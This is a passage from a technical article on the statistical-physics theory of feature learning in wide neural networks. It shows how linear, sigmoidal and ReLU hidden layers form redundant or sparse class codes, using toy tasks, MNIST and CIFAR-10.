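Suppose the training inputs are orthogonal, and a new input has an overlap of 0.6 with one training input of the first class, 0.3 with one of the second class and 0 with all the others. The mean prediction is then 0.6 for the first class, 0.3 for the second and 0 for the third, whatever features the hidden layers have learned.

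The learned features do reduce the variation between networks. Individual networks drawn from the posterior all fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. The expected squared error of a single network on output r splits into two parts:

⟨[yᵣ − fᵣ(x; Θ)]²⟩ = [yᵣ − fᵣ(x)]² + ⟨[fᵣ(x; Θ) − fᵣ(x)]²⟩

The first is the squared bias, the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the individual networks' predictions around that average. Since the bias is the same with learned and random features, any difference in expected error must come from the variance.

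Suppose the new input above belongs to the first class and its overlap with itself is 1. The squared bias on the first output is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The training inputs leave a fraction 1 − 0.6² − 0.3² = 0.55 of the new input unexplained, and predictions can differ between networks only because of this part. With random features and a readout prior variance of 1, the prediction variance is 0.55 and the total error is 0.71. In the non-lazy network with one hidden layer and 500 units, the variance is 0.71 × 0.55/500, or about 0.0008, so almost all of the error of 0.16 comes from bias.

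This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of feature learning, because the two networks have different priors. At zero temperature, lowering the prior variance of the random-feature network reduces its prediction variance in proportion and leaves its mean prediction unchanged. With a prior variance of 1/500, its prediction variance would also be only about 0.001, although typical outputs under that prior would be far smaller than the targets. Averaging the outputs of many random-feature networks would also remove the variance.

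Depth weakens the advantage. With the scaled readout prior, the variance is of order P^((L−1)/L)/N. For N = P = 100, this is 0.01 with one hidden layer and 0.1 with two.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested these predictions on the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 from the MNIST dataset, using a network with two hidden layers and N = P = 100. The last hidden layer showed an analog code on the training images and on 100 test images, and the kernel for the test images had clear blocks. The test error, averaged over 1,000 images, was lower than the Gaussian process theory predicts for random features. Because the mean predictions are identical, they attribute the improvement entirely to the lower variance.

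For new inputs, the learned part of the kernel has the same form as for training inputs, with the mean predictions f(x) in place of the targets. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 1, the hidden layer will represent that image like a 1. The clear blocks in the test kernel are therefore not independent evidence that the learned features improve the predictions. In a related result, Braun and colleagues found that low generalization error in their linear networks does not require a task-specific hidden representation.

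The mean predictions are equal only if the models also fit the training targets exactly. Bhandarkar and Hanin ran ridge regression with the kernel obtained after one gradient step. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, which shrinks predictions towards zero. The learned kernel's predictions equaled the original kernel's multiplied by a factor of at least 1, which partly undid this shrinkage. Without the ridge penalty, the factor was exactly 1.

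With a penalty, the larger predictions had less bias but varied more between training sets. They reduced the overall error when the inputs varied especially strongly along one direction, that direction was related to the target, and the noise in the targets was not too large. For inputs with no preferred direction, the learned kernel never outperformed the original one with the best ridge penalty.

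The constraint that fixes the mean prediction does not apply to nonlinear networks, because their kernels can change in ways that alter how the networks combine the training examples. Lauditi and colleagues found that predictors with learned features outperformed lazy ones for a two-layer network that had to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

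## Sigmoidal units: large groups of units share a code

Sigmoidal networks lack the rotational freedom of linear ones. After training, the units in their last hidden layer form a few large groups. Units in the same group have nearly the same readout weights and respond to the same classes.

The upper limit on the activations explains why the groups are large. Suppose k of 500 units respond to a class with activity 1 and the rest are silent. To produce an output of 1, each active unit needs a readout weight of 500/k, and the squared weights add up to 500²/k. With 250 active units, the weights are 2 and the sum is 1,000. With five active units, the weights are 100 and the sum is 50,000. The prior penalizes this sum, so it strongly favors networks in which many units respond to each class. Unlike a ReLU unit, a sigmoidal unit with activity 1 cannot compensate for a smaller readout weight by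 responding more strongly.

The distribution of a single unit's readout weights explains why the units form separate groups instead of a continuum. The preceding argument does not explain this separation.

### Why the readout weights take only a few values

Recall that a unit's readout weights a have a probability proportional to exp[−P E(a)]. In the toy task, the energy E(a) becomes

E(a) = ½ Σᵣ aᵣ² − Σ_c p_c G(h_c)

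Here p_c is the fraction of inputs in class c. The drive h_c = Σᵣ aᵣ t_cᵣ combines the unit's readout weights with the shared numbers t, which are the same for all inputs of a class. The drive measures how strongly the targets favor activity for class c in this unit. In the function G(h) = log⟨exp(hφ(ξ))⟩, the angle brackets denote an average over a standard Gaussian variable ξ.

The slope of G at h_c equals the unit's mean activity for class c. For a linear unit, G(h) = h²/2, so the slope grows without limit, the energy is quadratic and it has a single minimum. For a sigmoidal unit, the slope is close to 1 when the drive is strongly positive and close to 0 when it is strongly negative. In both ranges G is almost a straight line, so the energy there is a bowl whose lowest point depends on which classes are active:

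aᵣ ≈ Σ p_c t_cᵣ, summed over the active classes c

Each code has its own bowl, with the lowest point in a different place. A code survives only if the drives at its lowest point also have the right signs. The code 0-0-0 never survives, because its readout weights would be close to zero, and a unit with zero readout weights follows the prior, under which its mean activity is ½ rather than 0.

For large data sets, nearly all units lie at the lowest minima, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky write as

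P(a) = Σ_γ P_γ δ(a − a_γ), with P_γ ∝ exp[−P E(a_γ)]

where γ numbers the minima, a_γ is the readout vector at minimum γ, and δ is a spike of zero width. On average, a fraction P_γ of the units has the readout weights a_γ and the code that goes with them. With a finite data set, each spike widens into a narrow Gaussian. For P = 500, its standard deviation is at least 1/√500, or about 0.045.

Several groups can coexist only if their minima have almost exactly the same energy. If one group is ten times as large as another, their energies differ by only (log 10)/500, or about 0.005. A difference of 0.1 would shrink the less favorable group by a factor of e⁵⁰, leaving it with no units. In the toy task, the codes 1-1-0 and 1-0-1 have equal energies by symmetry because the second and third classes are equally large, but no symmetry relates either code to 0-1-1.

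Several codes are almost equally good because the network must fit its targets. If the values of t made the code 1-1-0 clearly better than all the others, almost every unit would have it, and the network would give the same outputs for the first two classes, which contradicts the targets. Fitting the targets therefore requires values of t at which no single code is clearly best. Similarly, melting and freezing bring ice and water in an insulated container to the one temperature at which both can exist.

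### Fixed readout weights, variable activity

The units in a group share their readout weights but do not respond identically. Given its readout weights, a unit's preactivation for an input μ of class c has the distribution

P(zμ | a) ∝ exp(−zμ²/2) exp[h_c φ(zμ)]

This expression contains no factor of P. All P inputs determine a unit's readout weights, so a larger data set fixes them more precisely. In the toy task, however, a preactivation belongs to a single input, and the width of its distribution does not change as the network and the data set grow.

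For example, before accounting for the Gaussian, a drive of 5 favors full activity over silence by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, but over half activity by a factor of only about 12. The unit will therefore usually respond strongly to inputs of this class, but sometimes only moderately. The outputs average over hundreds of units, so these deviations largely cancel. In the trained networks, the mean activity of a group clearly shows its code, and the scatter around the mean is relatively small.

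### Four codes on the toy task

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested the theory on the toy task with N = P = 500, 520 input dimensions and one hidden layer. The targets were 1 for the correct class and ½ for the other two. Most units in the sampled networks had one of three codes, 1-1-0, 1-0-1 or 0-1-1, and a small group had a fourth, 1-1-1.

A unit with code 1-1-0 has positive readout weights for the first two classes and a negative one for the third, and the other two-class codes follow the same pattern. Together, the groups identify the class, even though no group responds to only one class. An input of the first class activates groups 1-1-0 and 1-0-1, which both raise the first output. Group 1-1-0 also raises the second output, but 1-0-1 partly offsets this increase. Similarly, 1-0-1 raises the third output, and 1-1-0 partly offsets that increase.

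The distribution of the readout weights for the first class had three separate peaks: a negative one for 0-1-1, a middle one for 1-1-1, and a positive one for both 1-1-0 and 1-0-1. The theory, with the correction for finite P, predicted all three. The small middle peak is a demanding test because the size of that group of units depends exponentially on its energy.

The equations for t have other solutions, which describe different coding schemes for the same task, including two with only three codes each. The relative probability of the schemes depends on E(t), the energy function from the saddle-point approximation, which describes the whole layer instead of one unit. A scheme whose energy is higher by ΔE is less probable by a factor of exp(−N ΔE). With 500 units, a difference of 0.02 would make a scheme about 20,000 times less probable. The four-code scheme has the lowest E(t) and is the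 one that appeared in the samples, so the most probable scheme under the posterior is not one with the fewest codes.

The groups within a layer can coexist only because their energies E(a) are nearly equal. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky did not find the energies E(t) of whole schemes to be nearly equal, so one scheme dominates.

### How the targets change the codes

The same network develops other codes if the target for the incorrect classes changes. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky raised this target, y₋, from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the inputs, the labels and the correct-class target of 1 the same.

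| Target y₋ for the incorrect classes | Codes in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

The codes for a single small class disappear first, followed by the code for the large class alone. The correct class has the highest target in all four cases, so picking the highest output would give the same answers on the training data. The sigmoidal function leads to large groups in every case, but their codes depend on the convention chosen for the target values.

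An idealized calculation, which is not part of the published theory, illustrates where this dependence could come from. In it, there are three equally large classes, each unit's activity is exactly 0 or 1, and y is the target for the incorrect classes.

First, let a third of the units have each of the codes 1-0-0, 0-1-0 and 0-0-1. For an input of the first class, only the group 1-0-0 is active. Its readout weight for the first output must be 3, because a third of the units has to produce an average of 1. Its weights for the other outputs must be 3y. The squared readout weights of a unit then add up to

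3² + 2 × (3y)² = 9 + 18y²

Now let a third of the units have each of the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1. Two groups are active for every input, and both contribute to the correct output, so a weight of 1.5 for each coded class is enough. For an incorrect output, one active group contributes 1.5 and the other contributes its weight for the class it does not code. These must add up to 3y, so the latter weight is 3y − 1.5. The sum of squares is

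2 × 1.5² + (3y − 1.5)² = 6.75 − 9y + 9y²

| Target y for the incorrect classes | Squared readout norm per unit, one-class codes | Squared readout norm per unit, two-class codes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | 9.18 | 5.94 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The difference between the two sums is 9(y + ½)². It is zero at y = −½ and grows as y increases, which fits the loss of one-class codes in the experiment. Two-class codes have the advantage because a higher y makes the outputs for different classes more similar, and two-class groups respond more similarly to different classes than one-class groups do.

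The calculation also suggests why the code 1-1-1 appears at y₋ = 0.5. If a tenth of the units switch from two-class codes to 1-1-1, the lowest possible squared norm falls from 4.5 to 4.33 at y₋ = 0.5 but rises from 5.94 to 6.36 at y₋ = 0.1. Introducing such a group lowers the norm only when y₋ is above about 0.34. At high y₋, all outputs have a large common part, which units that respond to every class can supply while adding little to the norm.

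At y = 0.1, the readout norm alone already favors two-class codes, but the sampled network still had both kinds. The calculation leaves out the penalty on the input weights that drive the units to saturation, the fluctuations in the units' activity and the unequal class sizes of the toy task. It also assumes exact saturation, which gives a weight of 0 for the uncoded class at y = 0.5, whereas the sampled weights were negative. If active units reach only 0.9 and inactive ones still output 0.1, the weights become about 1.68, 1.68 and −0.20, which have the observed signs.

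At y = −½, one-class and two-class codes remain tied even when the input weights are taken into account. Reversing the signs of all input and readout weights leaves their prior probability unchanged. It also turns each activity φ into 1 − φ, so every one-class code becomes a two-class code. The outputs change only by the average readout weight for each class, which is zero at this target value.

### Noise and the loss of the codes

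Too much noise destroys the codes. With the targets 1 and ½, they disappear between T = 0.07 and T = 0.08. At T = 0.01, the layer had the same four codes as in the main experiment. At T = 0.07, only part of the layer had codes, but the distribution of the readout weights still had several peaks. At T = 0.08 and T = 0.1, it had a single peak.

The theory accounts for this loss. At a temperature above zero, the condition that determines t becomes

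⟨aᵣ φ(zμ)⟩ = yμᵣ − T tμᵣ

so the outputs may miss the targets by T tμᵣ. The errors have a limited size, so t must be small at high temperatures. The drives are then weak, the sigmoidal units stay far from saturation, and the separate bowls in the energy merge into one. A layer with a single minimum cannot separate three classes well. If all units have the same readout vector a, the output for class r is aᵣ times the mean activity for the input's class, and no choice of these numbers reproduces the targets. The loss of the codes therefore coincides with a failure to fit the data.

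Other theories of learning contain similar transitions. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, studied the weight posterior of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. At finite width, their theory predicts that a network abruptly aligns with the target function at a point that depends on the noise and the number of training examples. The basic version predicts the onset fairly well but greatly underestimates how much generalization improves afterwards.

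An older line of work examines whether hidden units take on distinct roles abruptly or gradually as the number of training examples grows. It uses the soft committee machine, a network with one hidden layer and fixed readout weights, which learns to imitate a "teacher" network with the same architecture. All the hidden units do nearly the same thing when there are few examples, but each aligns with a different teacher unit when there are enough. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) shows that this change is abrupt for more than three sigmoidal units, and that the unspecialized state can persist even with very large training sets. For ReLU units, the change is always gradual. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) confirms the ReLU result with a calculation that,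 unlike the earlier one, is not limited to high temperatures.

These results show that the activation function can determine how units specialize as well as what they specialize in. In the committee machine, each unit ends up with its own role, whereas in the toy task hundreds of units share one. Four temperatures are too few to tell whether the class codes appear abruptly as the temperature falls. The partly coded layer at T = 0.07 might indicate that coded and uncoded units can coexist, as they could at an abrupt transition.

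### Frozen codes in the last layer

In a fully connected network, two units in the same layer can exchange all their incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's outputs or probability. Every solution therefore has many equally probable versions in which different units carry the codes. If six units carry three codes, with two units per code, there are 90 possible arrangements. With 500 units, the number is astronomically large.

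Permutation symmetry breaking means that high barriers separate these arrangements. For a unit to change from 1-1-0 to 1-0-1, its readout weights must pass through values between the two minima, where the energy is higher. With P = 500, an energy rise of 0.05 would make these intermediate values less probable by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion. In a linear layer, the weights can rotate from one arrangement to another without crossing such a barrier.

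Samples from the toy task are consistent with this picture. Each sigmoidal unit's readout weights stayed at one peak throughout sampling and did not vary noticeably in size, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe them as frozen. The units' activity still fluctuates from sample to sample, but around a mean that keeps the same code.

The symmetry is broken within a single sampling run, but not in the posterior as a whole. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise notes that specialization of units resembles symmetry breaking but does not remove a network's exact permutation invariance. Over many runs from different random starting points, each unit would have each code with a frequency proportional to the size of the group that shares that code. The theory can therefore predict how many units have the code 1-1-0, but not which ones.

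### Drifting codes in the first layer

In a network with two hidden layers, only the codes in the last layer freeze. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled such a network on the toy task, with 500 units per layer and the targets 1 and ½. Units in the second layer had the same codes in the first and last samples. The first layer also had a redundant coding scheme in both samples, but its units had switched codes in between. Reordering this layer's units in the last sample made the pattern match that of the first sample. The first layer therefore preserves its coding scheme as a whole while individual units drift between codes. The same drift occurred in a smaller two-hidden-layer network trained on handwritten digits.

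The proposed explanation is that first-layer units can switch codes during sampling because they have no readout weights. The sampler moves only their preactivations, whose distribution has several connected peaks, so units can pass from one peak to another. This distribution can be rewritten with an auxiliary variable that replaces the readout weights and also concentrates at a few values, one for each code, but the variable is only a mathematical device that the sampler does not move. In the last layer, the sampler moves the preactivations together with the readout weights, and the gaps between the permitted readout weights keep units from switching codes.

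This account is qualitative and does not give the height of the barriers in either layer, so the evidence that the last layer freezes while the other drifts comes from the sampling runs. A longer run or a network of a different size could in principle show occasional switches in the last layer too.

### Codes on images

To see whether the codes carry over to new inputs, van Meegen and Sompolinsky also trained sigmoidal networks on images. With one hidden layer, a unit's average preactivation m for a new image follows from its preactivations for the training images exactly as in a linear network. Its average activity for the new image is

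φ(m/√(1 + πv/2))

where v is the part of the new image that the training images leave unexplained.

The new input from the earlier example overlaps by 0.6 with a training input of the first class and by 0.3 with one of the second, so v = 0.55. A unit with code 1-0-0 might have preactivations of 2 and −2 for these two training inputs, and so activities above 0.99 and below 0.01. For the new input, m is 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the average activity is only about 0.71. If the two overlaps were equal, m would be 0 and the average activity ½, so the code would vanish. A code therefore generalizes to new inputs only if images of the same class resemble one another more than images of different classes.

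Handwritten digits meet this condition. For the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, with N = P = 100 and y₋ = −½, the hidden layer had a clear redundant code on the training images. Its groups responded to either one or two classes, as expected from the tie between the two kinds of code at this target value. The code persisted on 100 test images, with deviations on some, and the test kernel had clear blocks. The outputs were close to the targets except on particularly difficult images.

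The error on 1,000 test images was lower than the Gaussian process theory predicts for random features. As in linear networks, most of the improvement came from lower variance between networks, although the mean prediction was also slightly better. The theory closely matched the sampled mean predictions, even though it ignored fluctuations of the preactivations to make the calculation feasible. The results were similar when the researchers randomly projected the images onto 50 dimensions, which gave twice as many training images as input dimensions.

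When trained on grayscale photographs from three classes of CIFAR-10, again with P = 100, the network developed the same kind of code on the training images, but the code disappeared on test images. There, the kernel showed no class structure and the predictions were almost random. A clear code on the training data therefore does not show that the units have learned features that identify the classes in new images.

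The largest experiment used all ten classes of CIFAR-10 in color, with 50,000 training images, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and y₋ = −0.1. The last hidden layer again showed a redundant code on the training images, and this time the code carried over to test images to varying degrees. The network classified 45% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The larger training set probably helped, but its effect can't be isolated because this network also differed from the three-class one in width, depth and use of color.

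## ReLU units: a few units carry the classes

A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so a ReLU network does not need large groups of units to reach its targets. After van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained one on the toy task, three of its 500 units carried the three classes, and the other 497 contributed very little to the outputs.

### One strong unit in place of many weak ones

ReLU is homogeneous, which means that φ(cz) = cφ(z) for any positive number c. Suppose we multiply both the readout weights a and the preactivations z of a single unit by c. Its contribution to the outputs, aφ(z)/N, then grows by a factor of c². With σₐ² = 1/P, the unit's cost under the prior is

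½P aᵀa + ½ zᵀK₀⁻¹z

and this also grows by c². For c = √N, both grow by a factor of N. In a layer of 500 units, one unit at about 22 times the usual strength therefore contributes as much as 500 ordinary units, at the same total prior cost.

A ReLU layer can reach its targets with a few units that each contribute about N, instead of every unit contributing about 1.

### Splitting the layer into outliers and bulk

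For a given value of the shared numbers t, the posterior is a product with one factor per unit. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky take n units, the outliers, out of this product and rescale them by writing a = √N ā and z = √N z̄. Homogeneity then turns the logarithm of an outlier's factor into

N [ −½P āᵀā − ½ z̄ᵀK₀⁻¹z̄ + āᵀtᵀφ(z̄) ]

Since N multiplies the whole expression, only its stationary point matters in a wide network. An outlier's readout weights and preactivations therefore both take fixed values, which satisfy

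ā = (1/P) tᵀφ(z̄)

K₀⁻¹z̄ = φ′(z̄) t ā

Here φ′(z̄) is 1 for inputs that activate the unit and 0 for the others, so only the inputs that activate an outlier shape its response.

The toy task shows what these equations require. Take an outlier that responds only to class c, which contains a fraction p_c of the inputs. Let z̄ now stand for its single response to that class, and let t_c stand for the shared numbers of the class. The equations become ā = p_c z̄ t_c and z̄ = t_cᵀā. Inserting the first into the second gives

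p_c |t_c|² = 1

The result does not depend on the size of the outlier. If t_c were smaller, the prior cost would outweigh the benefit of responding, and the outlier would shrink. If t_c were larger, the outlier would grow without limit and overshoot the targets. At the value in between, the cost and benefit balance for an outlier of any size, and the targets determine its size.

This also explains why ReLU units do not form groups like those in a sigmoidal layer. A saturated sigmoidal unit has a definite best readout weight. For a strongly driven ReLU unit, the benefit and the penalty both grow with the square of its size, so there is no preferred size for many units to share.

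The remaining N − n units form the bulk. They all have the same readout vector a₀, whose entries are of order 1, and their preactivations fluctuate. A layer of only bulk units could not classify, just as a sigmoidal layer with a single minimum could not. ReLU activity is never negative, so each output would have the same sign for every input, but the targets in this experiment are 1 for the correct class and −½ for the others. The binary task, which has a single output with targets +1 and −1, needs outliers for the same reason.

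At zero temperature, the outliers and the bulk together have to fit the targets:

Y = (1 − n/N) ⟨φ(z)⟩ a₀ᵀ + Σᵢ φ(z̄ᵢ) āᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the n outliers. This derivation shows that a few units can carry the classes, but it does not predict how many will, because van Meegen and Sompolinsky assume the value of n.

### Why linear units do not concentrate

Linear units are also homogeneous, so one strong linear unit could replace 500 weak ones with the same total squared weight. But linear layers have a rotation symmetry, and nearly every rotation of a concentrated solution spreads it over the whole layer.

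With 500 linear units, the readout weights for one class form a 500-entry vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. The largest entry typically accounts for about 2% of the vector's squared length, and the probability that any entry accounts for at least half is around 10⁻⁷⁴. Concentrated solutions exist, but they are so rare that sampling will in practice never produce one.

ReLU breaks this symmetry because rotating the activations generally makes some of them negative, which ReLU does not allow. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) make the same distinction for models of the brain, where a squared penalty preserves the rotation symmetry but a ban on negative activity breaks it. They illustrate this with two units that represent two independent variables.

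Suppose both variables vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit that follows one of them needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, and two such units have a total mean squared activity of 2.67. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, each unit follows a mixture of both variables and needs an offset of 1.41, which raises the total to 4.67. An energy penalty therefore favors one variable per unit, although Whittington and Dorrell note that this depends on how the variables are distributed.

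A related effect appears in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), activations in an 18-unit layer clustered along the axes of individual units when the network used a variant of ReLU. The symmetries of the activation function were a good predictor of such structure.

Breaking the rotation symmetry removes the reason linear units spread out, but it does not by itself explain why ReLU units concentrate. As in the earlier example with 100 units, several weaker units can replace a strong one without changing the outputs or the prior density. An outlier can, for instance, split into four units with the same code, each with half the readout weights and half the activity.

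*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) illustrates this freedom with a theorem about training without noise. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, one output and orthogonal inputs, trained from very small weights by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

While the weights are still tiny, the units turn towards a few directions. One group of units then grows until it fits the positive labels, and later another group grows to fit the negative ones. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, the network reaches a solution with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, even though training doesn't penalize that sum. Minimizing the sum determines what the units in each group respond to, but not how many units the group contains, so many units can point in the same direction.

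The theorem does not apply directly to networks with the proportions of the toy task, because it assumes that each group has at least one unit whose initial preactivations are nonnegative on all the inputs the group will fit. With 250 such inputs, a random unit meets this condition with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰.

The same kind of count, though rough and beyond the published theory, suggests why posterior sampling favors a single outlier per class. A unit with code 1-0-0 must have negative preactivations on the 250 inputs from the other two classes. Since the inputs are orthogonal, a random unit's preactivation is negative on each of them independently with probability ½. The code therefore reduces the range of weights available to the unit by a factor of nearly 2²⁵⁰, whereas a bulk unit has no such restriction. Splitting one outlier into four restricts three more units, which makes the arrangement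 roughly 200 orders of magnitude less probable.

### Three outliers on the toy task

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled a ReLU network with one hidden layer, N = P = 500 and 520 input dimensions. The layer had three outliers, each active for a different class. An outlier's readout weight was positive for its own class and negative for the other two.

Solving the equations for this task gives the outliers much larger readout weights than the bulk units. If we neglect the bulk, the outlier for the largest class has readout weights of about 17, −8.5 and −8.5 and an activity of about 29. It contributes 17 × 29/500, or about 1, to the first output and about −½ to each of the others, matching the targets. The outlier for the second class has readout weights of about −7, 14 and −7 and an activity of about 35. Including the bulk changes these values by less than 10%. The bulk units have readout weights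 of about 0.13 for the largest class and −0.06 for the other two.

The sampled distribution of readout weights for the first class matched the theory. Besides the large bulk peak, it had one positive and one negative outlier peak. The negative peak was twice as high as the positive one because the outliers for the two small classes have the same readout weight for the first class.

Two outliers could not have produced the target outputs without the bulk. For each output, the targets across the three classes add up to 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. Two units could produce these outputs only if each unit's activities across the three classes also added up to zero. ReLU activities are never negative, so they add up to zero only if they are all zero. Linear units don't have this limitation because their activities can be negative.

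In a ReLU layer, the prior also favors outliers that respond to one class over outliers that respond to two. In a sigmoidal layer, one-class and two-class codes are equally good at y₋ = −½. Each input that activates a ReLU outlier adds to the prior penalty, while the other inputs add almost nothing. In the toy task, the total penalty is about 2.1NP for three one-class outliers and about 3.0NP for three outliers that each respond equally to two classes.

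Both the outliers and the bulk kept their readout weights throughout sampling, so permutation symmetry is broken here, as in the last layer of a sigmoidal network. The earlier count suggests why an outlier does not gradually exchange roles with a bulk unit. The two would have to share the code during the exchange, and halfway through, both would need to be inactive for the other classes. Having two such units is roughly 70 orders of magnitude less probable than having one.

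### Sparse coding with active units

Sparse coding here means that few units carry class codes, not that few units are active. In the toy task, these two counts differ greatly.

Bulk units stay close to the prior, under which a ReLU unit is active on half of the inputs and has a mean activity of about 0.4. So roughly 250 of the 500 units are active for any input. Their activities add up to about 200, while the outlier for the largest class has an activity of only 29.

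The kernel still has clear class blocks. For two inputs of the largest class, the single outlier adds 29²/500, or about 1.7, to the overlap. The bulk adds only about 0.16 under the prior for any two different inputs, whether or not they belong to the same class.

The bulk's activity depends only weakly on the class. In the solution for the toy task, its mean is about 0.48 for the largest class and 0.35 for the other two. This difference is small compared with how much a single unit's activity varies between inputs, but averaging over hundreds of units would reveal it. The average would still not distinguish the two small classes from each other.

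### Two hidden layers

The analytical theory of ReLU networks covers only one hidden layer, so the evidence for deeper networks comes from sampling. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky ran the toy task on a network with two hidden layers, N = P = 100 and 120 input dimensions, with the same targets, 1 and −½. Each hidden layer had three outliers, one per class.

The bulk showed no sign of the classes in the first layer but carried a weak class signal in the second. This is probably because the second layer receives its input from the first, where the outliers already separate the classes. Every second-layer unit, even one with random weights, therefore responds similarly to two inputs of the same class. The first layer receives the original inputs, which are orthogonal and so lack this similarity.

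The same first-layer units were outliers in the first and last samples, and none had switched roles with another outlier or a bulk unit. First-layer units in the sigmoidal network did drift between codes, so the lack of readout weights cannot by itself explain drift. A first-layer outlier would still have to pass its role to a far less active unit. The restriction on silent inputs may create a barrier in the first layer too, but no calculation has tested this idea.

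A single small network also doesn't show how the result depends on width. Outliers are typically √N times as large as the bulk, a factor of only 10 for 100 units, compared with 22 in the larger network with one hidden layer.

### Handwritten digits

For the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, van Meegen and Sompolinsky used one hidden layer with N = P = 100 and the same targets. Again, three outliers each coded for one class. Their preactivations were negative on training images of the other digits, so ReLU set their activations on those images to zero. The code generalized to 100 test images, and the test kernel had clear blocks.

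To make the theory tractable for images, they neglected the bulk and replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation while solving the equations. The prediction for a new input x is then a sum over the outliers:

fᵣ(x) = Σᵢ āᵢᵣ φ(k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁺z̄ᵢ)

Here K₀⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K₀, or the ordinary inverse if K₀ is invertible. Unlike the formula for sigmoidal units, this one needs no correction for the part of x that the training inputs don't explain, because that part changes a preactivation by order 1, which is small compared with an outlier's response of order √N.

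For the new input from the earlier example, with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.3, the first outlier responds at 0.6 of its usual strength and the second at 0.3. With targets of 1 and −½, the outputs are 0.45, 0 and −0.45, which exactly match the mean prediction of a linear network.

The two networks differ if the second overlap is −0.3. The linear network subtracts the second class's targets and predicts 0.75, −0.6 and −0.15. In the ReLU network, the second outlier outputs zero, so the network predicts 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The nonlinearity therefore changes the predictions when an outlier's preactivation is negative.

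On the digits, this simplified theory's predictions were close to the sampled ones, so the bulk contributed little to the mean outputs. The error on 1,000 test images was lower than the Gaussian process theory predicts for random features. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky attribute the improvement to lower variance between networks, as they do for linear units. The outliers make the classes easy to find in the hidden layer, but this experiment gives little evidence that they much improve the average prediction.

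### The three activation functions compared

In the three-class toy experiments, the linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks had different targets for the incorrect classes (0, ½ and −½, respectively), so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the activation function. The equations suggest that ReLU codes, like sigmoidal ones, depend on this target.

If each outlier responds to one class, its readout weights are proportional to that class's targets. If we ignore the bulk, inputs of another class will also activate the outlier when the two classes' target vectors have a positive inner product. The inner product of (1, −½, −½) and (−½, 1, −½) is −0.75, so the outlier stays inactive for the other class. The inner product of (1, ½, ½) and (½, 1, ½) is 1.25, so outliers that respond to only one class would not be a solution. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky do not report a ReLU network with these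 targets.

The binary task is therefore the only like-for-like comparison of all three functions. The digit experiments also allow a comparison of the sigmoidal and ReLU networks, which both had one hidden layer, N = P = 100 and targets of 1 and −½. The sigmoidal network developed large groups that coded for one or two digits, while the ReLU network had three outliers. The linear network in the digit experiments is not comparable because it had two hidden layers and a different target.

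| | Linear | Sigmoidal | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weights in the last hidden layer | One Gaussian centered on zero | A few narrow peaks | One value of order 1 for the bulk and a few values of order √N for the outliers |
| Units per code | No separate codes; all units respond to all classes | A large group, often hundreds of units | One outlier per class in the three-class experiments |
| Freezing during sampling | None; codes drift freely | Frozen in the last layer, drifting in the first layer of a two-layer network | Frozen in both layers of a two-layer network |
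| Scope of the theory | Any fixed number of hidden layers, with explicit solutions | Equations for any fixed number of hidden layers, solved numerically; further approximations for images | One hidden layer, with the number of outliers put in by hand; bulk neglected for images |

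## Which codes ordinary training reaches

Samples from the weight posterior show which codes are most probable, but practitioners train networks by gradient descent, usually with some weight decay and without the noise that would make training sample the posterior. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky therefore also tracked networks during training on the toy task, with and without this noise. Sigmoidal networks hardly needed it to reach their predicted code, but ReLU networks did.

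### Fitting first, sharpening later

The networks in these runs were small, with one hidden layer, N = P = 100 and 120 input dimensions. Each run started from random weights with the variances of the prior. With Langevin noise, training had two phases. The training error first fell rapidly to near zero. It stayed there during the second, much longer phase, while weight decay reduced the squared weights.

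A rough class code was already visible at the end of the first phase. In the sigmoidal network, the second phase sharpened it into the redundant code found by posterior sampling. In the ReLU network, the early code was not yet sparse, but it became sparser during the second phase until three outliers encoded the classes. A run that stops as soon as the training error reaches zero would therefore show only the rough version of either code.

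Van Meegen and Sompolinsky then removed the noise, which leaves ordinary gradient descent with weight decay. The sigmoidal network went through the same two phases and reached the same code, with less variation among the units of a group. From some random starting points, a few units ended up with a different code. In the ReLU network, a code involving all the units appeared after the first phase and became sharper during the second, but remained less sparse than the code from noisy training. This happened in every run, though they don't give the number of runs. They think the network probably gets stuck in local minima that noise would help it escape.

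### One strong unit or many weak ones

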